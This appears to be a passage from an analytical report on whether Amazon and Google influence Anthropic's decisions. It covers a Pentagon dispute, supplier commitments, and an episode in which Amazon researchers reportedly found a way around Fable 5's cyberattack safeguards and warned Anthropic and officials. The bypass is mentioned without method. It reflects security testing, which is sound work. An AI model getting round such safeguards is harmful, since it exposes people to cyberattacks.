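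On 3 March, Amodei told an investor conference that Anthropic was still trying "to deescalate the situation", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO*. Many investors wanted this, but Anthropic had obvious reasons of its own to seek a settlement. It did not drop the exceptions. The talks failed, the government applied the label, and Anthropic challenged it in court. In August 2026, a court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind.

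The investors therefore tried to influence how Anthropic handled the dispute, but they had no visible effect on the policy that caused it. Amazon and Google did not punish Anthropic by withholding money. Google signed a $10 billion investment agreement in March, during the dispute, and Amazon signed its own in April. The cloud marketplaces also supplied nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of the year, so the cloud companies kept selling Claude.

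The reports by Reuters, Albergotti and Mathews do not mention any contact between Google and either Anthropic or the Pentagon about the dispute. Google may have stayed out of it, or its conversations may have remained private.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Three months later, Amazon contributed to a much more serious setback for Anthropic. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic.

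On 11 June Jassy mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call arranged to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to make the company's role look accidental.

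The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and then banned it from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening. They returned on 1 July.

The effect on Anthropic was large, but it is hard to say how much was due to Amazon. GeekWire, citing Axios, reported that at least five companies raised concerns with the administration before the order. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad after the dispute with the Pentagon.

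Jassy's intention is also unclear. He almost certainly knew about those bad relations, but he may not have expected an order that would take the models away from everyone. The episode hurt Amazon too, since it sells Claude and owned a large stake in Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Nobody has reported that Amazon asked Anthropic for anything or offered to keep quiet in return for a concession. The warning is therefore poor evidence that Amazon used its commercial position to control Anthropic.

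It does show that Amazon can affect Anthropic's business without votes, a board seat or a breach of contract. Amazon's researchers tested the model, and government officials took Jassy's call because he runs one of the world's largest cloud companies. Amazon could have done the same without owning any shares. Anthropic could not easily prevent such warnings, and trying would harm security, because outside testing can find real dangers.

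Anthropic argued that the weakness was relatively simple and that other public models could find the same information. According to Reuters, David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often criticised the company, wrote that Amodei had "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On either account, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 when the government left it little choice, not because Amazon had found a flaw in it.

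### Decisions against a backer's interest

Anthropic's choice of suppliers is probably the best sign that neither investor controls its commercial policy. In May 2026 Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. Yet it has promised Google a higher minimum over a shorter period, or about 50 percent more per year. It has signed large agreements with Microsoft and SpaceX, and it sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon's two main competitors.

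Amazon would presumably have liked more of Anthropic's computing business. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is only about 12 percent of its $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments, and its minimum to Google is about 14 percent. Either company may receive more than its minimum, and Google also benefits from other agreements for its chips. But an investor with real control over Anthropic's purchasing would hardly have let so much money go elsewhere.

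One weakness in the evidence is that Anthropic needs so much computing power that no single company may have been able to supply it. Amazon might therefore have accepted the agreements with Google and Microsoft because it had no more chips to offer. A clearer test would be a case in which Anthropic bought from Google even though Amazon had spare capacity at a reasonable price, but no such case is public.

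Anthropic has also disagreed with its backers' allies over regulation. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans. Much of the industry opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Amazon and Google help to fund, criticised it, though a trade group does not always speak for every company that supports it.

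These are all decisions that became public. If Anthropic gave up a plan because it expected Amazon or Google to object, there might be no threat, meeting or document to find. The UK regulator's review found no sign of this with Google in 2024, but Anthropic's cloud sales and computing commitments were much smaller then.
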